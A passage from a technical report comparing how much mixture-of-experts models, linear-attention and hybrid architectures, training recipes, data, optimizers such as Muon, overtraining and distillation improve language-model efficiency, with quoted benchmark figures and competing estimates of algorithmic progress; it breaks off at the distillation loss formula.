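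These comparisons hold memory equal but not compute. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so a dense model performed several times as many operations as a mixture-of-experts model with the same total parameters. At equal active parameters, and so roughly equal operations, extra experts improved knowledge a great deal and reasoning only a little. The mixture's weakness in reasoning therefore appears when memory, rather than compute, is the constraint.

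Jelassi and colleagues also compared models with equal perplexity, a measure calculated from the loss. The mixtures did better on world knowledge and about equally well on reasoning. Two models can thus predict text equally well on average while one answers factual questions more accurately.

### Equal parameters, compute and data

Li and colleagues ran a stricter test, giving the mixture and the dense model the same total parameters, training compute and data. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion, varying the activation rate, the share of parameters active for each token. A lower rate reduces the compute needed per token, so the mixture can train on more tokens with the same total compute.

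The best activation rate was about 20%. At this rate, a 2-billion-parameter mixture had an error 0.0064 bits per character lower than a dense model with the same compute, and 0.0049 higher than a dense model with 1.8 times the compute. If error falls linearly with the logarithm of compute between the two dense models, the compute-equivalent gain is about 1.4. Mixtures beat the dense model with the same compute only when their activation rates were between roughly 15% and 48%.

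The 20% mixture needed 4.6 times as many training tokens as the dense model to use the same compute. Li and colleagues equalized the data by training the mixture on a smaller dataset for several passes. Its validation error rose slightly but stayed below the dense model's, which is their main evidence that the mixture does better under strictly equal resources.

The results on individual tests are less clear-cut. Li and colleagues compare 7-billion-parameter models on 16 tests, giving the dense model 1.9 times the mixture's compute. The mixture trained on fresh data won 12 of the tests, which is impressive with about half the compute, but it lost the other four by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Two of those four test programming.

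With repeated data, the mixture won only four tests and tied one. Its MMLU score fell from 32.9 to 24.6, about what guessing among four answers would give. Li and colleagues report that repetition hurts knowledge much more than reasoning. They also report that after fine-tuning on example answers, the 20% mixture with repeated data outperformed both the dense model and the mixture with fresh data, so part of the loss may be temporary. These models were all weak by current standards, and differences of a point or so between them mean little.

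The apparent conflict with *Mixture of Parrots* seems to come mostly from differences in compute. Li and colleagues used the operations their mixtures saved to train them on more text. At the best activation rate, these mixtures beat dense models on average in reasoning and mathematics as well as knowledge. Above that rate, they did better than dense models on knowledge but worse on reasoning before fine-tuning, the same pattern Jelassi and colleagues found. A mixture can therefore gain knowledge without losing reasoning, but this takes a well-chosen design and much more data.

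Models trained with the same number of operations can also differ in training time. Routing breaks large matrix calculations into smaller ones, which chips handle less efficiently. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate that mixture-of-experts models train at roughly 50 to 80% of the efficiency of a dense model. At the lower end of that range, the lost time would more than cancel a 1.4-fold gain in compute.

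### A fixed state instead of a growing memory

Attention gives each token a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values so far:

y_i = Σ_j exp(q_i·k_j/√d) v_j / Σ_j exp(q_i·k_j/√d)

Here j runs over all tokens up to i, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weight of an earlier token depends on how well its key matches the current query. Since any token might matter later, the model has to store all the keys and values in a cache that grows with the length of the text.

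Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product φ(q_i)·φ(k_j), where φ is some function that transforms each vector. The query then no longer depends on j and can move outside the sum:

Σ_j (φ(q_i)·φ(k_j)) v_j = (Σ_j v_j φ(k_j)ᵀ) φ(q_i)

The sum in brackets is a single matrix. The model adds each new token to it and can then discard the token. According to *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026), this state holds d² + d numbers for each attention head, however long the text. State space models such as Mamba update their state by a different rule, but its size is also fixed, as is the older LSTM's.

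Gated DeltaNet, a recent relative of linear attention, uses much less memory than standard attention. Merrill and colleagues calculate that for a text of about 32,000 tokens, one layer of standard attention stores 512 MiB (a MiB is roughly a million bytes), while a layer of Gated DeltaNet stores 1.05 MiB. A common variant of attention that shares keys and values between heads stores 128 MiB.

### How much can a fixed state copy?

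A fixed state can hold only a limited amount of information. Suppose a model reads L arbitrary tokens and then has to repeat them. Once it has read them, its output depends only on its state. A state of n bits has 2^n possible settings, so the model can produce at most 2^n different outputs. With a vocabulary of D tokens there are D^L possible texts, so the share that the model can copy correctly is at most

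2^n / D^L

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove that a model with a fixed-size state of n bits can copy every text of L tokens only if n is at least L · log₂ D, where D is the vocabulary size. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so a state of one million bits can copy at most about 64,000 arbitrary tokens. Each token beyond this limit divides the highest possible success rate by 50,000. More parameters or more computation per token would not help, because the bound concerns only the information the model carries forward from the text.

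The bound applies to random tokens, but ordinary text is more predictable, so a good model could compress it. Modern states are also large. The Gated DeltaNet layer above holds about 8.8 million bits, enough in principle for more than 500,000 random tokens. A standard attention layer uses about 131,000 bits to store one token, far more than the 15.6 bits the token carries. To copy everything, a model with attention needs memory that grows with the length of the text, but that memory could grow far more slowly than it does now.

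In experiments, models with a fixed-size state fail long before they reach the bound. Jelassi and colleagues trained Transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-size-state model. An LSTM with 40 million parameters did not learn the task at all with the examples available.

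A second experiment trained the models on strings of at most 50 letters and then tested them on longer ones. As the strings grew longer, Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero accuracy almost immediately, while the Transformers declined gradually. A Transformer with a modified way of encoding positions was almost perfect on strings of up to 1,000 letters. It began to fail when a string contained repeated sequences of five or more letters, which suggests that it found its place by looking for the last few letters it had written.

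The same weakness appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia, a family of Transformers, with Mamba models of similar size that were trained on the same text and had slightly lower perplexity. The models read a phone book and then had to give one person's number. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion. The two families answered questions about short paragraphs equally well, but Mamba's scores fell faster as the paragraphs grew longer.

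Mamba's disadvantage depends on having to store the whole text. When Jelassi and colleagues gave the models the search key before the text, a fixed-state model could detect the key and discard the rest. Mamba and the LSTM then handled longer texts perfectly and outperformed some of the Transformers. Fixed-state models can also be better than Transformers at tracking a small piece of information that changes over time. Jelassi and colleagues cite an artificial task of this kind on which LSTMs easily handle unfamiliar inputs but Transformers fail.

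### Recall against speed

In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how much speed users gain by accepting weaker recall. They first trained several architectures to look up values in lists of key-value pairs, varying the size of the state. Within each architecture, a larger state almost always improved recall. But some architectures recalled more than others at the same state size, so better design can also move the frontier between recall and state size.

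They then built Based, which combines linear attention over the whole text with exact attention over a short window of recent tokens, such as the last 64. They trained Based, Mamba and a strong modern Transformer, each with about 1.3 billion parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens.

| Measure | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated per millisecond | 0.99 | 24.28 | 25.69 |
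| Perplexity (lower is better) | 7.26 | 7.43 | 7.48 |
| Information extraction, SWDE | 42.0 | 30.8 | 25.9 |
| Information extraction, FDA | 73.2 | 24.4 | 12.9 |
| Questions about a text, SQuAD | 36.2 | 30.5 | 28.2 |
| Commonsense tests, average | 47.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |

The three models have similar perplexity and commonsense scores, so a buyer who saw only these rows would probably choose one of the fast ones. But on FDA, which tests extracting information from documents, the Transformer scores more than five times as high as Mamba. This difference doesn't appear in the commonsense scores because those tests use short texts and require little recall.

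Based improves on Mamba in all three recall tests at nearly the same speed, but it closes only a small part of the gap between Mamba and the Transformer. Its speed advantage over the Transformer also depends on the conditions. With 360 million parameters and a different input length, Based generated 47.2 tokens per millisecond and the Transformer 23.8, so Based was about twice as fast rather than 24 times as fast.

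### Hybrids of attention and fixed-state layers

Many newer models use full attention in some layers and fixed-state layers in the rest. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, for example, combines attention with Mamba layers. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that NVIDIA trained matching hybrid and Transformer models with 8 billion parameters and got comparable results on alignment benchmarks after post-training. It also reports that the released models are at least as accurate as similar-sized Transformers and generate text up to three times as fast, but those Transformers came from other developers and differ in much more than architecture.

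*Exact Linear Attention* (2026) quotes speed figures for Kimi Linear, a hybrid model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. With a million tokens of context, the model reportedly takes 1.84 milliseconds to generate each token, compared with 11.48 milliseconds for a design that uses attention throughout. The paper also says that linear attention reduces cache size by 75 to 90%. These second-hand figures cover only speed and memory, so they don't show whether the model loses any ability.

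Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, ran a more detailed test. They started from the institute's Olmo 3 7B, a Transformer in which three quarters of the layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. In Olmo Hybrid, they replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet and kept full attention in the remaining quarter. They closely matched the two models' parameter counts and training speeds, and trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. Both models can still attend to the whole preceding text in every fourth layer, so the comparison tests only the replacement of sliding-window attention.

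Gated DeltaNet updates its state matrix S with each token:

S_t = α_t · S_(t−1) · (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each token. The factor α lets old content fade, the bracket changes what the state holds under the current key, and the last term writes the new value. If β is above one half, the bracket reverses the sign of the stored content along that key, which lets the layer swap two items.

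A model that can track swaps can follow a shell game, in which someone repeatedly exchanges objects under cups. A Transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for arbitrarily long sequences, assuming a standard but unproven conjecture in complexity theory. A fixed-state model can follow the swaps but cannot look things up in an arbitrarily long list. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can do both, for example when a program swaps its variables and then uses one of them to look up an entry in a list. In their tests on such artificial tasks, only the hybrid stayed accurate as both the list and the number of swaps grew. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves limits on attention-only models for related tasks without assuming the conjecture.

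In the full-scale training run, the hybrid reached the Transformer's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. It matched the Transformer's MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens, a gain of about 2. Results on individual tests are more mixed. In the table, mid-training is a further stage on selected data, and the institute did not use the last four tests while developing Olmo 3.

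| Test | Olmo 3, after pretraining | Hybrid, after pretraining | Olmo 3, after mid-training | Hybrid, after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| LBPP (programming) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
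| BBH (varied reasoning) | 48.6 | 52.2 | 65.9 | 68.6 |
| MMLU Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| DM Math | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

After pretraining, the hybrid leads on five rows and trails on four, including both programming rows. The programming results fit poorly with the theory, whose main example is running code, although writing a program is a different task from tracing one. After mid-training, the hybrid leads on seven rows and trails by 0.1 on the other two. However, its mid-training recipe differed from the other model's in using the data selected for the larger Olmo 3 32B, doubling the batch size, and merging two separate runs. Some of the hybrid's recovery may therefore come from the recipe, so the pretraining columns are the cleaner comparison of architectures.

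Hybrids do not strictly dominate Transformers, even in this table, though Merrill and colleagues use the word "dominate". However, the hybrids' remaining losses to Transformers after mid-training are small enough to be due to chance.

The hybrid also did mostly better on long texts. On RULER, a benchmark of finding and using information in long inputs, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3, when both used the same method to extend their context windows. The paper emphasizes a larger gain, to 85.0, but that result also involves a newer extension method. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3, 92.8 to 95.8.

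Combining Gated DeltaNet layers with attention layers reduces memory use, but the memory still grows with the length of the text. With the variant of attention that shares keys and values, three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer together store about 131 MiB at 32,000 tokens, about a quarter of the 512 MiB that four attention layers store. Nearly all of the 131 MiB belongs to the single attention layer.

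### Which predictions improve

In a follow-up, *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) examined where the hybrid's lower loss comes from. They gave Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid the same prose, code and markup and compared their losses on each token. The hybrid's loss was lower by 0.038 nats on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and by 0.024 nats on function words, such as prepositions. A difference of 0.04 nats means the hybrid gave the correct token about 4% more probability.

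The hybrid's advantage over the Transformer almost disappeared when the next token continued a long phrase that had already occurred in the text, which a model can copy. The advantage was also smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones. In an artificial test where the models had to close a bracket or tag, the Transformer did better at every distance from the opening one. The hybrid did better at remembering which of two people or objects had a certain property.

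Li and Merrill also analysed three smaller models with a billion parameters each: a Transformer, a hybrid and a model with only fixed-state layers. Late in training, the fixed-state model and the Transformer had about the same average loss. But the fixed-state model had a loss 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher on tokens that continued a repeated five-token phrase, and a lower loss on content words that did not continue such phrases. The hybrid had the lowest loss of the three on those content words and no comparable weakness in copying repeated phrases.

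Hybrids seem to remove most of the trade-off between recall and a small state, though they must keep some attention to do so. The evidence is still narrow, because the same institute trained the models, ran the tests and published both papers.

### Rankings that change with scale

The ranking of architectures at one model size can also be wrong for another. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) studied ten architectures and found that the best one could change with scale. The ten included the Switch Transformer (an early mixture of experts) and the Performer (an early form of linear attention).

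More recent models show the same effect on individual abilities. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, Mamba outscored the Based model on the SWDE extraction test at 360 million parameters, 25.6 to 22.8, but at 1.3 billion it lost, 25.9 to 30.8. The gap between Mamba and the Transformer on FDA grew from 51 points to 60 over the same increase in size.

Researchers disagree about whether the best mixture-of-experts design depends on model size. Li and colleagues found the same optimal activation rate, 20%, at 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They cite another study in which the best share of inactive experts rose with model size, but they suspect that its larger models had too little training. Their own models differ in size by less than a factor of four, so their result doesn't show whether the same rate is best for much larger models. The matched comparisons of hybrids with Transformers are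 similarly limited, because they stop at 7 or 8 billion parameters.

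## How far do training recipes and better data move the frontier?

Developers can improve a model without a new architecture by changing its training recipe or its corpus, the text it learns from. The recipe covers the optimizer, which adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of text, and settings such as the learning-rate schedule and the initialization. Most estimates of algorithmic progress don't separate recipes from data, although the two may affect a model's abilities differently.

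### Seven recipes crossed with seven corpora

In a small-scale experiment from September 2026, researchers measured how much training recipes and data each contributed to progress between 2019 and 2025. They picked one published model recipe and one public corpus for each year. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and include small changes to the Transformer as well as better optimizers and initializations. The corpora start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They end with UltraFineWeb, a far larger web collection that uses much more sophisticated filtering, such as training a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model.

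The researchers trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best way to split each budget between parameters and tokens. They ranked the models on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They could not use loss because some corpora are more predictable than others. The table gives the compute-equivalent gains from 2019 to 2025.

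| What changed | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe only | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Corpus only | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Both | 1.57 | about 15 |

Better data saved about three times as much compute as better recipes. The joint gain is surprisingly small, however, given that the two separate gains multiply to about 44.

The researchers nevertheless concluded that the gains are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a model that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variance in scores. But if the gains were independent in terms of compute, the joint gain should be near 44, which is higher than the measured value. The shortfall may arise because the curves of score against compute differ in slope, so the same number of points can correspond to different amounts of compute. Noise may also contribute, since each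 score came from a single run. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined individual components, so multiplying separately measured gains generally risks overstating the joint gain.

The recipe figures are probably less reliable than the data figures. The researchers tuned mainly the learning rate, and they expect the true uncertainty to be larger than their error bars. One recipe, NeoX, did better than GPT-2 at the smaller budgets and worse at 10¹⁹ FLOP, even though it had lower loss on held-out educational text.

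### More learning or different learning?

The corpora did not improve steadily either. The Pile is newer than OpenWebText, but models trained on it did much worse on OLMES. It combines 22 sources, including medical and scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions, patents and parliamentary proceedings. The researchers suggest that little of this specialized text helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

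They also expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger budgets, where the smaller corpus would run out of text. That limit hardly mattered in the experiment. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on roughly 6 billion tokens, fewer than the 9 billion in OpenWebText.

A model trained on the Pile uses part of its training compute learning to predict patents and case law. It presumably becomes better at this than a model trained only on web pages, but OLMES has no questions that test this ability. The Pile looks worse than web-only data on this benchmark, but the ranking might well be reversed on a test of legal text.

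The same reasoning applies to the 12-fold gain. If the makers of later corpora kept only the pages that most resemble exam preparation, part of the gain reflects a shift in capability towards the tested subjects. The rest would be a real improvement, for example from removing spam and duplicates. A single benchmark average cannot separate the two. The researchers say that tests of coding or problem-solving would give very different numbers, and that different ways of selecting data would probably work best on them.

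This kind of data gain is still valuable to someone who wants the tested abilities. But the model trained on newer data does not necessarily dominate the older one, because it might be worse at whatever the filter removed.

The 12-fold gain may also shrink in larger models, because they can absorb more of the low-quality text that takes up scarce capacity in a small model. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run might have to repeat it dozens of times. The researchers say this works worse than using a larger corpus of lower average quality.

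Recipes, by contrast, may matter more at scale. The researchers think recent model research has helped mainly by making large training runs possible, because it prevents instabilities and saves memory. Runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP rarely have these problems. The experiment also used one tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens throughout, so it didn't measure gains from better tokenizers or gains on long texts. Its data excluded text written by paid experts and synthetic text from stronger models. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 therefore applies to small models trained on public web text, and it could be quite different for a frontier model.

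### Optimizers against a well-tuned baseline

Optimizers are easier to compare, because researchers can keep the corpus fixed and measure the loss directly. AdamW, long the standard choice, updates each parameter w separately:

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

Here m is a running average of the parameter's gradients, which measure how the error changes with w, and v is a running average of their squares. The learning rate η sets the step size, λ sets how strongly w is pulled towards zero, and ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for parameters with large and small gradients.

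Muon, introduced in 2024, updates each matrix of parameters as a whole. The averaged gradients form a matrix that can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths. Muon updates the parameters with UVᵀ, which gives all directions the same strength. Computing UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication. SOAP and Shampoo use different matrix calculations.

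Developers of new optimizers have often claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested such claims with eleven optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer one setting at a time until no further change helped. This search took too much compute for the largest models, so they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller ones.

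Much of the advantage claimed for new optimizers came from poorly tuned baselines. In a GPT-3 recipe that many papers had copied, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. That equals the speedup claimed for many new optimizers.

With careful tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Matrix-based optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast on models of up to 520 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The speedup at 1.2 billion did not carry over to benchmarks. After 193 billion training tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.15 on ten tests and the Muon model averaged 66.98, and each scored higher on five. A scaling law fitted to these runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

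Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) later challenged that prediction in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They suspected that poor settings for the larger models caused the decline, so they derived rules for changing the learning rate and weight decay as a model grows. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo remained about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect rules, the advantage quickly vanished. Small errors matter because a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute.

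The group that reported the decline then found a way to reduce it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hyperball, a method that fixes the overall size of each weight matrix so that training changes only its direction. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed 20 to 30% more tokens to match Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match ordinary Muon. In a single comparison at 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, though the researchers chose the settings for both by hand.

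Improvements on Muon look modest so far. On a public benchmark with a fixed model and dataset, tuned Muon took 3,325 steps to reach a loss of about 3.28, compared with 5,625 for the AdamW baseline, which was run only once. A successor called NorMuon took 3,250 steps, 2% fewer than Muon. Adding Hyperball to Muon lowered the loss slightly but didn't save steps.

Large developers have begun to use Muon anyway. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-V4. The guide also repeats the claim that Muon is about twice as efficient as AdamW, but the carefully tuned comparisons support a smaller gain. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. The evidence for a real gain at scale is therefore fairly good,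 but the size of the gain is still unsettled.

Most of these comparisons count tokens or steps, but a step with Muon takes longer than one with AdamW. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at equal data and at equal time. At equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. At equal time, AdamW was ahead by 3 to 7% on the two language models, judged by average loss over training, while Muon was still ahead by about 20% on image classification.

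In language models with at most 34 million parameters, the optimizer took 56 to 70% of the training time with Muon and less than 10% with AdamW. The Muon code was a basic version running on one chip. Large models spend a smaller share of their training time on the optimizer, and the 2025 study by Wen and colleagues cites earlier work that brought the overhead below 10%.

The problem can persist in much larger models, though. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) covers models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters that generate output by gradually removing noise. Muon had a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time at all four model sizes. So which optimizer moves the frontier depends on whether the cost axis shows data or time, and on how well engineers have written the code.

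### Overtraining exchanges one cost for another

A developer can also train a small model on far more text than is optimal for its training budget. This practice, called overtraining, uses more training compute to lower inference cost. The Chinchilla rule is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, about 94 times as many.

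The formula behind the rule makes it possible to calculate the exchange. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss as

L = L∞ + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The table starts from the formula's optimum for 10²³ FLOP and shows how much training smaller models need to reach the same loss. The last column shows how many tokens each smaller model must process in use before its total compute, training included, falls below that of the largest.

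| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Operations per token in use | Tokens in use to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 30 billion | – |
| 7.5 billion | 2.6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 15 billion | 1.2 trillion |
| 3.75 billion | 12 trillion | 2.7 × 10²³ | 7.5 billion | 7.5 trillion |
| 1.9 billion | 620 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.75 billion | 260 trillion |

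Halving the model's size takes about 18% more training compute, which is well worthwhile for a company with many users. Halving it again more than doubles the training compute, and a third halving is impractical. Below about 1.4 billion parameters, no amount of text would let the model match the largest one, because the model-size term alone exceeds the largest model's entire reducible loss. The lower rows extrapolate the formula far beyond the data used to fit it, but the trade gets steadily worse under any formula of this shape.

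None of the four models dominates another if training and inference count as separate costs. Overtraining trades a higher training cost for a lower inference cost, which any developer could have done with the old algorithm. But an overtrained model looks like algorithmic progress on a chart of benchmark scores against price per token, because its buyers see only the lower inference cost.

Overtraining may also make a model harder to adapt. After the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers normally fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as helpful answers. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same fine-tuning to versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the versions with more pretraining always performed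 better. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several general benchmarks. It performed about as well as a version with half as much pretraining.

To find the cause, the researchers trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on up to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Early in training, the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, so training on more text still gives a better model after the noise is added. Later, the growing fragility outweighs the improvement, and more text makes the model with added noise worse. Fine-tuning followed a similar pattern. Smaller fine-tuning steps reduced the damage, but sometimes the model learned the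 new task less well.

Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Those models saw about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the small model and almost 1,900 for Llama 3. They may not have trained long enough for the harm to appear, or larger models may be less prone to it.

The harm may come from the learning-rate schedule more than from the amount of text. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that lowering the learning rate late in pretraining leaves the model in a "sharp" region, where small parameter changes have large effects on the loss, so fine-tuning overwrites more of what the model had learned. They also fine-tuned four models with 1 billion parameters at different learning rates. At the same fine-tuning loss, lower rates preserved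 more of the models' general abilities.

If this explanation is right, better schedules could avoid part of the harm without giving up the cheaper model. Rofin and colleagues also report better results from small fine-tuning steps than Springer and colleagues do. However, Rofin and colleagues compared losses on the fine-tuning examples themselves, while Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that performed best on new examples of the task.

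### Why estimates of the total disagree

Central estimates of total progress range from about 1.3-fold to 20-fold a year. Byrnes (2026) gives one of the lowest in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 amount to a factor of roughly 10 beyond the Transformer itself, or about 30% a year. This includes a factor of up to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for newer tricks. He leaves out better data, longer context windows, reasoning and code written for particular chips.

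Byrnes raised his guess from 3 to 5 after readers objected. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the experiments had not covered, and credited Muon alone with a factor of about 2. The comparisons above suggest a smaller factor for Muon, but the general objection is reasonable. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a much higher figure in a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, guessing that progress is now about 4-fold a year. His team had estimated 1.68-fold in 2020, but he says that estimate left out hardware and the efficiency of running models on it, which the new figure seems to include. He describes progress as a series of "compute multipliers", which are like compute-equivalent gains expressed in dollars. He writes that companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2,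 sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10.

A 4-fold yearly gain sustained for seven years would add up to about a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. He suspects double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips but be able to use only 40% of their capacity, down from 60%, because larger numbers of chips are harder to connect. If its engineers then restore the share to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though the extra computing power is already counted in the larger number of chips. Some readers replied that Amodei was describing only the current rate, which would make the seven-year total much smaller.

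As a check on his own view, Byrnes compares GPT-2 with nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open project, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, a reduction of about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests a rough split of this reduction into four factors. The table adds them one at a time and converts each running total into a yearly rate.

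| What the estimate counts | Gain over seven years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms (factor of 5) | 5 | 1.26 |
| Also better data (factor of 8) | 40 | 1.69 |
| Also code tuned to the hardware (factor of 2.5) | 100 | 1.93 |
| Also cheaper hardware (factor of 6) | 600 | 2.49 |

The first two rates are close to those from the experiment with seven recipes and seven corpora, which were 1.24 for recipes and 1.57 for recipes and data together. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because Byrnes chose the factors to show that his view could account for the total. Only the 600-fold fall in cost was measured, and that was for a small model and a modest target.

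Amodei's figure appears to include everything in the table. On a logarithmic scale, this broader definition accounts for about 60% of the gap between 1.26 and 4. The rest could come from private data and methods, larger gains at scale, a recent acceleration, or the double counting that Byrnes suspects.

Anson Ho, who led the study that found the eight-month halving time, estimates faster progress than Amodei does. His best guess, in a newsletter post for Epoch AI, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Some of the estimates he collected from other studies are higher, at 16-fold or 20-fold a year. His own guess includes better data and the training that follows pretraining, but not cheaper hardware. The second row of the table is therefore the closest comparison, and moving from 1.26 to 1.69 covers about a seventh of the distance to 10 on a log scale.

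Post-training probably explains some of what remains. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about 10-fold on certain science and mathematics benchmarks, though such a jump may not happen every year. His earlier study measured loss on fixed collections of text, and Byrnes says better training data improves that loss only slightly. Estimates based on benchmarks attribute much more of the progress to data.

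Measurement problems may explain another part. Many of the estimates Ho collected compare the training compute of models from different companies that have similar scores, and a few unusual pairs can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 5-fold efficiency gain in a month, or about 240 million-fold in a year if that pace continued.

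Ho is uneasy about what his guess implies. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a steady 10-fold yearly gain would make the newer model about a million times as efficient, even though their algorithms are fairly similar. He thinks that better data and gains that grow with scale explain most of this, but he is not convinced that they add up to a million-fold gain. The bottom of his interval, 2-fold a year, is close to the rates from small-scale comparisons. Those comparisons use little compute and mostly leave out training after pretraining, so they cannot rule out a much higher rate for frontier models.

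## What does distillation move, and who pays for the teacher?

Overtraining improves a small model by training it on more text. Distillation also improves a small model, called the student, but by training it on the outputs of a stronger model, called the teacher. The student may need far less training compute than a model trained directly to the same score. But someone has to train the teacher first, so the size of the saving depends on whether we count the compute used to train the teacher.

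### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A neural network that classifies images computes a score z_i for each possible label and converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used the formula

q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose a network gives a picture of a BMW the scores 10 for "BMW", 5 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At T = 1, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At T = 5, they are 67%, 24% and 9%, which makes it much clearer that a BMW resembles a garbage truck more than a carrot. The correct label alone does not contain this information.

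The student's training minimizes a weighted sum of two errors:

Loss = (1 − λ) · H(y, q) + λ · T² · H(p_T, q_T)

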